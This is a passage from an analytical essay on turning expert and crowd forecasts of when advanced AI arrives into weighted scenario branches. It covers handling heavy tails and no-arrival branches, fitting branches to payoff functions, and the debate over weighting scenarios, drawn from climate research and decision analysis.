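Few people would use these curves as their forecast, since by design they ignore all evidence about how close AI is. Their tail still matters for ordinary forecasts because people mix different views. Someone who gives 90 percent weight to the running example and 10 percent to Laplace's curve has a median of about 11 years but no finite mean. Davidson puts an initial weight of 10 to 20 percent on AGI being impossible, which alone rules out a finite mean.

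### Branches when arrival may never come

When the chance of no arrival is substantial, the late percentiles that three-point rules need may not exist. The Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 20 percent chance of no arrival by 2100, when the question's horizon ends. Its cumulative curve therefore reaches only 80 percent, so there is no P90 or P95 to use for a branch.

The simplest solution is to give no arrival its own branch and apply the rule to the other 80 percent. With extended Pearson-Tukey, the weights become

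$$0.8 \times 0.185 = 0.148, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.630 = 0.504, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.185 = 0.148,$$

and the no-arrival branch gets 0.20. Swanson's rule gives 0.24, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.20.

The dates have to come from the same 80 percent of the forecast, in which advanced AI arrives before 2100. The P5 of those arrivals is P4 of the whole forecast, because 5 percent of 80 percent is 4 percent. Likewise, the conditional median is P40 and the conditional P95 is P76. The dates in the table come from the lognormal fitted earlier to the panel's answers, with a median of 31 years and a sigma of 1.02.

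| Branch | Percentile of the whole forecast | Weight | Range it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | P4 | 14.8% | Before 2037 |
| 2050 | P40 | 50.4% | 2037 to 2072 |
| 2090 | P76 | 14.8% | 2072 to 2100 |
| No arrival by 2100 | — | 20% | After 2100, or never |

A lognormal fitted to the panel's conditional quartiles would instead put the last dated branch in about 2105, outside the period the quartiles cover.

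The three dated branches now closely match the forecast for arrivals before 2100. They give a mean wait of 27.8 years, compared with 28.0 in the forecast, and overstate the variance by 5 percent. The same rule applied to the whole lognormal would understate its variance by 38 percent. Setting the tail aside reduces the skewness from 6.5 to about 0.7, which is the kind of shape these rules were designed for.

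The late branch is also easier to defend than usual, because P76 falls between the panel's answers at 60 and 80 percent, so the analyst doesn't have to extrapolate beyond the last one. The early branch is weaker, since the panel's headline figures include nothing earlier than P20.

The weights look more exact than they are, because they combine the median answers to two separate questions. Suppose there are three experts:

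| | Chance of arrival by 2100 | Chance by 2050, if by 2100 | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert C | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives a 40 percent chance of arrival by 2050, but the median expert's chance is 25 percent. The average chance of no arrival by 2100 is 25 percent, not 20. An analyst with the individual answers could multiply each expert's probabilities first and then combine the results. If those answers aren't available, it makes sense to round the panel's weights to 15, 50, 15 and 20 percent.

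People who leave out the no-arrival branch usually do so by accident. They take the conditional dates from a headline and give them weights of 18.5, 63 and 18.5 percent, which implies that AGI is certain to arrive this century. In the panel's forecast, the no-arrival branch has more weight than either the 2031 or the 2090 branch. A team with time for only three scenarios could reasonably combine the 2090 and no-arrival branches into "after the early 2070s, if ever", with a probability of 35 percent.

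A forecast has no 95th percentile date (P95) if the chance of no arrival exceeds 5 percent, and no P90 if it exceeds 10 percent, so above those levels the analyst has to give no arrival its own branch. Metaculus users put 1.7 percent on dates after 2199, which is too little to be worth a branch in most scenario exercises. But if even a small part of that 1.7 percent stands for "never", the mean wait is infinite, and the analyst should report a mean only for arrivals before a stated date.

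### Remedies for the tail

The method from Bickel and colleagues, *working in logarithms*, applies Swanson's weights to the logarithms of the three waits. In the running example, it reduces the error in the mean from 5.1 to 0.7 percent and keeps 96 percent of the variance instead of 40 percent.

This accuracy depends entirely on the forecast being lognormal. The next table applies the method to two forecasts that aren't.

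| Forecast | Swanson's rule | Swanson's weights on logarithms | Mean of the full curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 15.6 years | 16.4 years | 16.5 years |
| Toby Ord's forecast | 35.7 years | 38.2 years | 48 years |
| Laplace's rule | 222 years | 302 years | None |

The late side of Ord's distribution is too long for a lognormal, and the method recovers only about a fifth of the missing twelve years. Laplace's curve has no mean, but the method still produces another plausible number for it.

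Branches chosen on the logarithmic scale may also work poorly for the wait itself. For lognormals truncated as Rose suggests, Bickel and colleagues propose a set with weights of 32, 37 and 31 percent on P10.9, P50 and P90.1. They say this set would remove all the errors in Rose's example, but it doesn't appear to. A truncated lognormal with a sigma of 1.67 has the same ratio of standard deviation to mean as Rose's example, and on that distribution the proposed branches still lose 57 percent of the variance, compared with 59 percent for Swanson's rule.

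*Truncation* always yields a finite mean, but that mean sometimes depends mostly on the analyst's choice of cut-off. The table gives the mean wait for arrivals before each of three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Running example: chance of later arrival | Running example: mean before cut-off | Laplace's rule: chance of later arrival | Laplace's rule: mean before cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.1% | 15.1 years | 42% | 36 years |
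| 1,000 years | 0.0002% | 16.5 years | 6.6% | 135 years |
| 10,000 years | Negligible | 16.5 years | 0.7% | 283 years |

Trying a second cut-off is therefore a useful test. If moving it from 100 to 1,000 years barely changes the mean, the choice of cut-off isn't important. If the mean changes as much as it does for Laplace's rule, it reflects the cut-off more than the forecast, and anyone who quotes it should also give the cut-off date and the probability that the cut-off excludes.

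Oil geologists also disagree about tails, in their case the tail of the distribution of field sizes. *The Fractal Nature of Hydrocarbon Deposits, 1*, a conference abstract, argues that field sizes only look lognormal because companies don't record fields too small to be worth developing. According to the abstract, the sizes really follow a fractal distribution, which has a Pareto tail and, in this case, no mean. But a region can hold only a finite volume of oil, which limits how large a field can be and gives geologists a natural point at which to cut off the tail. There is no comparable limit on how long AI might take, so the cut-off has to come from the planner's horizon, such as the life of a power station or the period that a pension fund must cover.

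The analyst also has to say how they handled the probability beyond the cut-off. Discarding it and scaling up the rest, as in the table, gives the expected wait if advanced AI arrives before the cut-off. Moving it to the cut-off date instead gives the expected number of years without advanced AI between now and the cut-off. For Laplace's rule and a cut-off of 100 years, the first method gives 36 years and the second gives 62.

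A separate tail branch is usually better than either remedy because it keeps the probability of late or no arrival explicit. It requires one more branch, and the planner has to judge how well the plan does if AI hasn't arrived by the cut-off. That is often easier than choosing a date for the branch, since the value of many plans stops depending on the date once arrival is far enough away.

If a calculation needs a date, the analyst can use the mean of the tail, provided it has one. In the running example, 2.3 percent of the probability lies after 2100, and the mean date of those arrivals is late 2140, 114 years from now. Adding that branch, and applying extended Pearson-Tukey to the arrivals before 2100, raises the share of variance kept from 63 to 89 percent. The mean comes out 1.7 percent too high instead of 1.5 percent too low. But the 2140 date comes from the lognormal formula, and no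 forecaster has offered an opinion about it. A Laplace tail would have no mean, so the branch should then be labeled "not by 2100".

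## Fitting the branches to the decision

Planners need to know how well a plan does on average. Most of the errors reported so far are in the mean date or the variance, which planners seldom need. A *payoff function* gives the value of a plan for each possible arrival date, and a good set of branches reproduces the average of that function over the full forecast. Branches that work well for one payoff function can work poorly for another, even when the forecast is the same.

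Decision analysts were slow to study how discrete approximations affect the results of an analysis. Smith complained in *Moment methods for decision analysis* (1993) that there had been little work on the subject. Woodruff and Dimitrov still objected in *Optimal discretization for decision analysis* (2018) that the standard shortcuts ignore the decision.

### A payment due on arrival

Suppose a government has promised to pay $1 million on the day advanced AI arrives, and money it sets aside until then earns 5 percent a year. In millions of dollars, a payment due in T years costs the government

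$$e^{-0.05T}$$

today. In the running example, this is $908,000 if AI arrives at the P5 date, $607,000 at the median and $75,000 at P95. The average over the whole forecast is $562,000.

The table shows how far several sets of branches miss this average, at 5 percent and at two other interest rates.

| Branches | Error in mean wait | Error in average cost, 2% interest | 5% interest | 10% interest |
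|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | −1.5% | −0.3% | +0.4% | +0.9% |
| Swanson's rule | −5.1% | −0.5% | −1.5% | +0.2% |
| 25-50-25 rule | −10.8% | +0.8% | +0.1% | −0.4% |
| Three equal bracket medians | −19% | +2.3% | +1.0% | −1.9% |
| Three bracket means (25-50-25) | 0 | −1.8% | −4.2% | −6.1% |
| Two-branch moment matching | 0 | −1.2% | −9.7% | −31% |

At 5 percent interest, the ranking of the rules by how accurately they reproduce the mean wait is almost reversed. The 25-50-25 rule gives $562,000, which is nearly exact, extended Pearson-Tukey gives $564,000, and Swanson's rule gives $553,000. Bracket means reproduce the mean wait exactly but give only $538,000. Moment matching, which also reproduces the variance and skewness, is the least accurate.

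The 25-50-25 rule's accuracy is partly luck. It uses the same dates as Swanson's rule but moves a tenth of the probability to the median, which raises the estimate by the right amount at 5 percent interest but too much at 2 percent. The three fixed rules are all within 1.5 percent at every rate in the table, so the choice between them matters little for this kind of payoff.

Bracket means underestimate the cost because it is a convex function of the date (its graph curves upwards). Take two equally likely arrivals, 10 and 60 years away. The payments would cost $607,000 and $50,000, an average of $328,000, but a payment due at the mean date, 35 years away, would cost only $174,000. The bracket mean method replaces the dates in every bracket with their mean, so the errors are all underestimates and can't cancel. About three quarters of the shortfall comes from the latest quarter of the forecast,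 where the method uses a date 41.4 years away.

The remedy is to average the payoff within each bracket and represent the bracket by the date that has that average payoff. For the latest quarter of the forecast distribution, that date is 32.6 years away. The weights stay at 25, 50 and 25 percent, and the branches now give the exact average cost.

The usual argument for matching moments, which Bickel and colleagues take from Smith, is that a polynomial can approximate most payoff functions, and the average of a polynomial depends only on the moments. But for a payoff like this one, the standard polynomial series is useless. It begins

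$$1 - 0.05T + \frac{(0.05T)^2}{2} - \frac{(0.05T)^3}{6} + \dots$$

Averaging the series over the running example gives 0.18 with two terms, 1.10 with three, −0.78 with four and 6.99 with five, while the true average is 0.56. The averages of the high powers of T depend on arrivals centuries away, which contribute almost nothing to the cost.

Bickel and colleagues also tested the methods on three payoffs for an oil field, whose value rose in proportion to its size, more slowly than its size, or faster. The 25-50-25 rule's estimates were too low by 11, 8 and 15 percent respectively. The rule did badly on all three because large fields were worth more, whereas late arrivals cost the government less. Their four-branch set for a sigma of 1 was within 1 percent on all three. But the same set is 14 percent too high for the government's payment at 5 percent interest, because most of its weight is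 on 2029 and 2030. Even in a spreadsheet, such a set is safe only if the payoff depends on little beyond the mean and variance.

The payment formula has the same shape as exponential utility, a common way to describe dislike of risk, so tests of the rules under risk aversion are relevant here. Keefer (1994), in *Certainty Equivalents for Three-Point Discrete-Distribution Approximations*, compared how well six three-point rules estimated the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that a person values as much as the uncertain one. For the payment, the equivalent is a sure date 11.5 years away. Keefer noted that some three-point sets match several moments exactly but still estimate the certainty equivalent poorly. Hammond and Bickel report in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations* that Keefer's test covered 169 beta distributions and four lognormals, and that extended Pearson-Tukey had the lowest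 error at several levels of risk aversion. That rule seems the best default for someone who doesn't yet know the payoff function.

### When the late tail stops mattering

In the running example, the latest 5 percent of arrivals account for 26 percent of the mean wait but only 0.3 percent of the average cost of the payment. Moving all of them to "never" would lower the average cost by about $1,600. More generally, when a payoff levels off for late dates, moving a small probability among those dates changes the average by at most that probability times the payoff's remaining range.

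This also removes the worst problem with forecasts that have no mean. Under Laplace's rule, the mean wait is infinite, but the average cost of the payment is finite, at $190,000. Extended Pearson-Tukey gives $172,000 and Swanson's rule gives $214,000. Those errors come mostly from the early end. Extended Pearson-Tukey, for instance, has no branch between those at 4 and 71 years, where much of the cost arises. A no-arrival branch causes no problem either, because the payment never falls due and its cost is zero.

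Other payoffs do depend on the tail. If an agency spends a fixed sum every year until AI arrives and doesn't discount, its average total is proportional to the mean wait, which has the difficulties already described. The problem is worse when costs grow. Suppose a liability grows by 5 percent a year while the money set aside for it earns 3 percent, so that its cost today is proportional to e^(0.02T). In the running example the average cost is infinite, because a lognormal tail falls more slowly than any exponential rises. Extended Pearson-Tukey gives 1.48 times the initial liability, and an analyst who saw only that figure could miss the problem, so the calculation needs a cut-off date.

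### A programme that has to finish first

Some plans are worth nothing unless they finish before AI arrives. Toby Ord's example of a book that needs five years to have an effect is roughly such a plan. The payoff of a plan like this drops suddenly at one date, and the fixed rules work badly for it.

| Length of programme | Chance that AI arrives first | Extended Pearson-Tukey | Swanson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
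| 3 years | 11.4% | 18.5% | 30% |
| 5 years | 24.4% | 18.5% | 30% |
| 9 years | 45.8% | 18.5% | 30% |

Neither rule has a branch between three and ten years away, so each gives all three programmes the same risk. This error can change the decision. Suppose a three-year and a five-year programme each cost $78 million, and each is worth $100 million if it finishes in time. Under the full forecast, the shorter one has an expected value of $88.6 million and the longer one $75.6 million, so only the shorter one is worth funding. Extended Pearson-Tukey gives both an expected value of $81.5 million, so both appear worth funding, while Swanson's rule gives both $70 million, so neither does.

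An analyst deciding on a single programme needs only the full curve, but the threshold may be part of a larger tree in which other things also depend on the date. In that case, Keefer and Bodily advise asking for enough points to draw a smooth curve, then fitting the branches to it, paying particular attention to the interval where the decision switches. The simplest way to do this is to put a bracket boundary at each threshold.

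For the two programmes, this means boundaries at three and five years. A further boundary at 20 years keeps the late tail separate.

| Arrival | Probability | Branch date that preserves the mean wait | Branch date that preserves the payment's cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 11.4% | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 to 5 years | 13.0% | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 5 to 20 years | 51.2% | 10.8 years | 10.4 years |
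| After 20 years | 24.4% | 41.9 years | 33.0 years |

These four branches give the correct risk for both programmes, and with the appropriate column of dates they also give the exact mean wait or the exact cost of the payment. Only the late date differs much between the columns. The results now depend on the probabilities at three and five years, so it's worth asking the forecaster for those two numbers directly instead of estimating them from a curve fitted to other percentiles.

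### Adding an uncertainty that depends on the date

A plan's value may also depend on what happens after arrival, such as how fast AI keeps improving. That speed probably depends on the arrival date, since whatever made AI arrive early might still be driving progress afterwards.

Keefer and Bodily handle this by putting the arrival date first in the tree. The forecaster gives P5, P50 and P95 for the date, then the same three percentiles for the other quantity given each of those dates, which makes twelve judgements and nine paths. Each path's weight is the product of its two branch weights. With extended Pearson-Tukey weights, the path through both medians gets 39.7 percent, the four paths through neither median get 3.4 percent each, and the other four get 11.7 percent each.

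The wording of the question should match the method. Under this rule, the forecaster has to imagine advanced AI arriving in December 2028, not "some time before 2031". With bracket methods, the question should be about the range.

Suppose the government owes displaced workers a support package on the day AI arrives, and the package is larger if AI keeps improving quickly. Interest is 5 percent, as before.

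| Arrival | Weight | Package at P5, P50 and P95 ($ billion) | Average package | Cost today of $1 due on arrival | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | 18.5% | 1, 2, 4 | 2.19 | $0.91 | 0.367 |
| January 2037 | 63% | 0.5, 1, 2 | 1.09 | $0.61 | 0.417 |
| October 2078 | 18.5% | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.55 | $0.08 | 0.008 |

The average cost is $0.79 billion. Multiplying the overall average package, $1.19 billion, by the average cost of a dollar, $0.56, gives $0.67 billion. This is 15 percent too low because the largest packages tend to fall due soonest.

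Keefer and Bodily's two-variable test also covered errors in the *covariance*, which measures how strongly two quantities move together. The quantities in the test are shares of a whole, so when one is large the other tends to be small. With nine paths, extended Pearson-Tukey had an average error of 0.4 percent, and Swanson's rule had 2.8 percent. Five bracket medians for each quantity, which need 25 paths, had an error of 24 percent, again because their outer branches are too close to the middle.

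These distributions were only mildly skewed, though. If both quantities are instead lognormal with a sigma of 1, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5, nine extended Pearson-Tukey paths understate the average product by 9 percent and the covariance by 19 percent. The method is still the right way to set out the problem, but it can't be relied on to keep errors below 1 percent in an AI forecast.

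The method also becomes laborious as uncertainties are added. With six that all depend on one another, the last alone needs 729 percentiles. Keefer and Bodily suggest a shortcut devised by Ronald Howard, which uses only the means, variances and covariances and needs 138 percentiles in all. But it replaces the payoff function with a quadratic. For the government's $1 million payment, a quadratic fitted at the mean date gives an average cost of $695,000 instead of $562,000. Leaving out the less important uncertainties would probably cause less error.

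### Letting the decision choose the branches

Researchers in *stochastic programming*, which uses optimization to choose plans under uncertainty, have turned this idea into a general method. They distinguish *distribution-driven* methods, which are meant to stay close to the original forecast, from *problem-driven* methods, which are meant to find scenarios that lead to good decisions. The fixed rules, bracket methods and moment matching are all distribution-driven.

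Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei (2021), in *Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization*, start from a long list of equally likely scenarios. For each one, they find the plan that would be best if that scenario were certain, and then calculate what this plan would cost in every other scenario. Let V_ij be the cost, in scenario j, of the plan that is best for scenario i. They then divide the scenarios into a chosen number of groups, and choose a representative r for each group C, so as to minimize

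$$\sum_{C} p_C \left|\, V_{rr} - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} V_{rj} \right|,$$

where p_C is the group's share of the scenarios and |C| is the number of scenarios in it. In words, the representative's cost under its own best plan should be close to the group's average cost under the same plan. Two scenarios can therefore share a group even if they look nothing alike.

In the running example, the five bracket medians are 2.8, 5.9, 10, 16.9 and 36 years away. The planner can choose a two-year programme worth $4 million or an eight-year programme worth $10 million, and either is worthless if AI arrives before it finishes. The short programme pays $4 million on all five dates, while the long one pays nothing on the first two and $10 million on the other three. The planner can therefore merge the first two dates into a branch with a weight of 40 percent and the last three into one with 60 percent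 without changing either programme's expected value. For this decision, 10 years belongs with 36 even though it is closer to 5.9. The long programme is the better choice, with an expected value of $6 million.

The published formula wouldn't reliably find those two branches, because it tests a representative date using only the best plan for that date. For an early date, that plan is the short programme, which has the same value on every date. The formula therefore rates an early date as a perfect representative of any group it is in, even one containing all five dates. A planner who kept only that date would choose the short programme. Keutchayan and colleagues derive their method from an error bound that covers every plan the planner might choose, but they check only one plan to save computing time. With two plans and five dates, this shortcut is unnecessary, and checking both plans gives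 the right groups.

In their tests, the method did much better than the alternatives. One set of problems involved designing a transport network before knowing which of 75 demand scenarios would occur. With ten representative scenarios, the method found a plan within 10 percent of the best cost in 86 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for *k-means*, a standard way of grouping similar scenarios, and 1 percent for random selection. Yet its representatives were the worst at matching average demand, which they overestimated every time. Keutchayan and colleagues say this shows that good decisions don't always require matching moments, but not that matching them is wrong in general.

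With only three representatives, the method came within 10 percent in 8 percent of the network problems. Those problems had many uncertain demands, so a single arrival date should be much easier, but the result suggests that three branches may be too few to support a complicated decision. On a different problem, where to locate service facilities, one well-chosen scenario out of 100 gave a plan within 3 percent of the best possible in all ten cases. Only 2 or 3 percent of the scenarios would have come within even 5 percent.

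*Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework for Power System Stochastic Operation* (2024) similarly groups scenarios by how well a plan made for one would work in another. It reports costs within 0.1 percent of the best on two electricity-scheduling problems.

Planners who care only about the worst outcomes can simplify further. Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace (2015), in *Problem-driven scenario generation*, show that planners can merge the scenarios that can't be among the worst under any available plan into one without affecting the measure of risk. Suppose an agency wants to minimize its average loss in the worst 10 percent of cases, and under every plan the loss is larger the earlier AI arrives. In the running example, those cases are arrivals before October 2029. The agency could use one branch for everything later and put its other branches before that date, where extended Pearson-Tukey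 has only one branch and Swanson's rule has none.

Branches made this way only suit the plans the analyst considered. If someone proposes a twelve-year programme, arrivals 10 and 36 years away no longer have the same consequences, so the groups have to change. A team publishing scenarios for readers with many different decisions can't tailor its branches to all of them, so it has more reason to stay close to the forecast.

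## Equal weights, probability weights and no weights

A team that writes scenarios for many kinds of readers still has to decide how likely to call each one. Giving every scenario the same weight is less neutral than it seems when the scenarios differ in arrival date, because the average date can come out much too early or much too late, depending on which dates the scenarios use.

### Equal weights on different dates

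The table gives a weight of one third to each of three dates from the running example, which has a mean wait of 16.5 years. The last column shows the error in the average cost of the $1 million payment due on arrival, at 5 percent interest.

| Dates with equal weights | Mean wait (years) | Error in mean | Variance kept | Error in cost of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P10, P50, P90 | 16.3 | −1% | 44% | −2.6% |
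| P5, P50, P95 | 21.2 | +29% | 102% | −5.7% |
| P25, P50, P75 | 11.6 | −30% | 8% | +4.2% |

The late date causes most of these differences. With equal weights, it represents the latest third of the forecast, everything after May 2042, where the average wait is 35.4 years. P90, at 36.0 years away, nearly matches that average, while P75 is too early at 19.6 years and P95 is too late at 51.8. On a symmetric forecast, all three sets would give the right mean, because the early and late errors would cancel. The errors in the cost of the payment are small because late dates barely affect it.

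The good result for P10 and P90 is partly luck. These percentiles are close to the P11 and P89 used in the equal-weight rule described earlier, and that rule suits mildly skewed quantities. With a sigma of 1.5 instead of 1, giving P10, P50 and P90 a weight of one third each would understate the mean by 14 percent.

The most tempting mistake is to weight the quartiles equally, because they are the three dates Metaculus publishes. Treating the three dates in its late-October forecast for general AI as equally likely gives an average arrival date at the end of 2031. The curve fitted to the same quartiles, with separate sigmas for its early and late halves, has its mean in 2036.

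It is safer to choose the weights first and then find dates to suit them. For equal weights, the analyst can divide the forecast into three equally likely brackets and use the mean of each. In the running example, these means fall in October 2030, April 2037 and May 2062.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Many teams publish scenarios without weights. Climate researchers argued over this practice for years, and most of their arguments also apply to AI. The dispute concerned the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The report contains 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, all assuming that governments adopt no climate policies. It describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". The organizers called the six main scenarios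 "equally sound", but denied that this meant "equally likely".

The two sides set out their positions in *Nature* in 2001. The climatologist Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the likeliest. (Nakicenovic had co-edited the emissions report.)

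The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarizes the arguments for and against assigning probabilities to scenarios. Supporters think that if experts don't provide probabilities, decision makers will make up their own, without the techniques experts have for controlling bias. Opponents think the uncertainty is too deep for an expert's probabilities to describe accurately.

Later in July 2001, two other climate scientists, Wigley and Raper, assigned probabilities to emissions scenarios, which the emissions report had declined to do. To estimate how likely each amount of warming was, they treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. They combined these with ranges for four other uncertainties, including how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and ran a simple climate model 109,375 times. This gave a 90 percent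 chance that warming between 1990 and 2100 would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C. The IPCC had given a range of 1.4 to 5.8°C without probabilities, and Wigley and Raper put the chance of exceeding 5.8°C at 0.6 percent.

Wigley and Raper used equal weights twice in their calculation. For the climate's response, they used 25 bracket medians from a probability distribution, so equal weights were correct. Equal weights had no such basis for the 35 emissions scenarios, which were written to explore different assumptions. Weighting them equally produced what Wigley and Raper call a "rather uneven" distribution of the heating effect, because an amount of heating counted as more probable if more scenarios happened to lead to it.

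The IPCC later called the equal weighting of scenarios the most controversial assumption in the study. Wigley and Raper had written that it needed more investigation. They suspected that some of the high-emission scenarios were too high, since they implied so much ozone pollution that governments would probably act against it for reasons other than climate change. Still, critics could dispute the assumption directly because it was explicit. Wigley defended the attempt in a press release carried by Newswise (2001): "If all scenarios are believed to be equally likely, it's difficult to plan."

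### Do the objections apply to arrival dates?

*Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, reviews the objections to assigning probabilities to scenarios. The most technical is that a rich scenario has no clear boundaries. If a scenario describes a world with high growth, strong global institutions and rapid innovation, it is hard to say which other worlds count as the same scenario, so a probability has nothing definite to refer to. The report accepts that this objection is much weaker when scenarios differ mainly in one number.

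An arrival date is one number, so a team can always say how likely arrival is between 2030 and 2040, but it can't give a probability for a detailed story set in those years, with named companies and political crises. The sensible solution is to attach the probability to the range of dates and tell readers that the story is one example of what could happen within it.

Another objection is that publishing a probability may change what people do and so make the forecast wrong. This could happen with AI, since the companies and governments that set the pace of development also read the forecasts. But *Global-Change Scenarios* points out that a vivid scenario without a probability could influence people just as much. The emissions report partly avoided this problem by assuming no climate policy, much as the AI Futures Project assumes no deliberate slowdown.

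Some opponents also say that users should judge the probabilities, because the users make the decision and live with its consequences. This works when a few well-informed users help to build the scenarios. But a team writing for the general public usually knows the evidence better than its readers do, so withholding its probabilities deprives them of useful information. Readers who disagree with the published probabilities can still use their own.

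The best argument for withholding probabilities is that experts sometimes disagree too much for any one set to be meaningful. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. The arrival of advanced AI seems to qualify. The forecasters discussed earlier disagree by decades, partly because they have different views of how AI progress works.

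Lempert and colleagues still give probabilities a role. They propose starting with a plan, looking for the futures in which it fails, and then asking how likely those futures would have to be for another plan to be better. One of their examples charts how probable severe climate damage and high climate variability would have to be to justify abandoning a particular strategy for cutting emissions.

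The same method works for the five-year programme from the last section, which costs $78 million and is worth $100 million if it finishes before AI arrives. It is worth funding if the chance that AI arrives first is below 22 percent. That chance is about 4 percent on the curve fitted to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and about 56 percent on the curve fitted to Metaculus. (The two forecasts define the event differently, but that doesn't affect the method.) A planner who can't decide between them only has to judge whether to give the Metaculus forecast more than about 35 percent of the weight, in which case the programme isn't worth funding.

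This is often easier than settling on a full set of probabilities, but the planner still has to make some judgement about likelihood. Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach involves subjective choices, such as which futures and plans to examine. The approach also requires an analyst who knows what the options are. Most readers of a published scenario set have no such analyst, so they need another way to decide how seriously to take each scenario.

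### How readers fill in missing weights

*Global-Change Scenarios* reports that many later users of the emissions scenarios assumed whatever probabilities they needed. Some derived them by counting scenarios, and others treated every value between the lowest and the highest as equally likely.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found a more general tendency of this kind. When an analyst lists a set of events and asks someone for the probability of each, the answers lean towards an equal split, so they change when the analyst divides the same possibilities differently. Fox and Clemen call this *partition dependence*. They suspect that people start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

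*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, which repeated a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, also found partition dependence, though it varied more with the context than expected. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same effect in two studies where people gave a lower and an upper probability for each event, so asking for a range doesn't seem to prevent it.

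A simple formula shows what this could do to a set of AI scenarios. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a person's stated probability as a mixture of what the evidence supports and an equal split. With n events on the list, one version is

$$\text{stated probability} = (1-\lambda)\,p + \frac{\lambda}{n},$$

where p is the probability that the person's evidence supports and λ is the strength of the pull towards equality. Someone with a λ of 0 ignores how the list is divided, and someone with a λ of 1 just counts the events.

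In the running example, arrival before 2037 has a probability of 50 percent. Suppose readers have evidence that supports this figure but see the forecast only as an unweighted list of scenarios. The table shows the probability they would give to arrival before 2037. The λ of 0.4 is invented for illustration.

| Scenarios shown | Reader with λ = 0.4 | Reader who counts scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| One before 2037, one after | 50% | 50% |
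| Three before 2037, one after | 60% | 75% |
| One before 2037, three after | 40% | 25% |

Splitting the early range therefore makes early arrival seem more likely, and splitting the late range does the opposite. A team may write more early scenarios for good reasons, for instance because readers can still act on them. But without weights, readers may take the extra detail as a sign that early arrival is more likely.

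This bias does no harm if every scenario covers an equally probable range, because equal weights are then correct. A team that doesn't want to publish weights should therefore choose its scenarios this way. It should avoid publishing the extended Pearson-Tukey dates without their weights. A reader who weights those three scenarios equally, as in the second row of the first table, gets an average arrival date of March 2048, almost five years too late, and puts 33 percent on the December 2028 branch instead of 18.5 percent.

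According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, readers shown three scenarios often pick the middle one and treat it as a confident prediction, so many scenario developers prefer an even number. This is a drawback of three-point rules when the branches are for publication. Readers may also ignore most of a long list. The IPCC published six emissions scenarios in 1992, and nearly all later analyses used only one or two.

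Partition dependence can also affect the original forecast if the analyst asks for probabilities of date ranges. One precaution is to ask separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will have arrived by the start of 2030, 2037 and 2047. Answers may still be pulled toward the equal split, which is 50 percent when there are two options. By the formula, a forecaster with a λ of 0.4 whose evidence supports the running example's 11, 50 and 76 percent would answer 27, 50 and 65 percent.

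Subtracting one answer from the next cancels the pull towards 50 percent, so the two middle ranges are in the right proportion to each other, although at 23 and 15 percent both are too low. The two end ranges are too high. Arrival before 2030 gets 27 percent instead of 11, and arrival after the start of 2047 gets 35 percent instead of 24. These two ranges matter most in an AI forecast, so it is worth also asking the forecaster for dates at fixed percentiles and discussing any large disagreement between the two sets of answers.

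### Weights in published AI scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the results, reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28 percent chance and the rapid one 23 percent, which leaves 49 percent for the moderate scenario.

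A reader objected in the comments that these weren't the chances of the scenarios coming true as written. The panel had considered which of the three would best match reality, so "slow" also covers a world in which AI progresses even more slowly than described. The institute agreed to correct this. The correction matters for using the scenarios as branches, because it means each one covers a range of outcomes and together they cover all of them.

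A second, more serious objection is that the institute reported the experts' average answer as a probability, when the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a more careful wording of the result, in which the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

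The two can be very different. One expert might be certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most of the others will choose "moderate". Another might see a 23 percent chance that everyone chooses "rapid" and a 77 percent chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23 percent, but the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of being the panel's most popular choice. The published figure is therefore at best a rough guide to the probability.

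The weight on rapid progress makes a big difference to some calculations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08 percent by 2030 if progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. The rapid scenario adds 0.23 percentage points to the overall risk if its weight is 23 percent, and 0.33 points if its weight is one third. That difference of 0.1 points is larger than the total risk in the slow scenario.

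Planners can't get arrival dates directly from these weights, because all three scenarios describe the same year. A 23 percent share for "rapid" in 2030 gives at most one point on the cumulative probability curve for the arrival of that level of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked the panel directly when it expects the rapid scenario to arrive.

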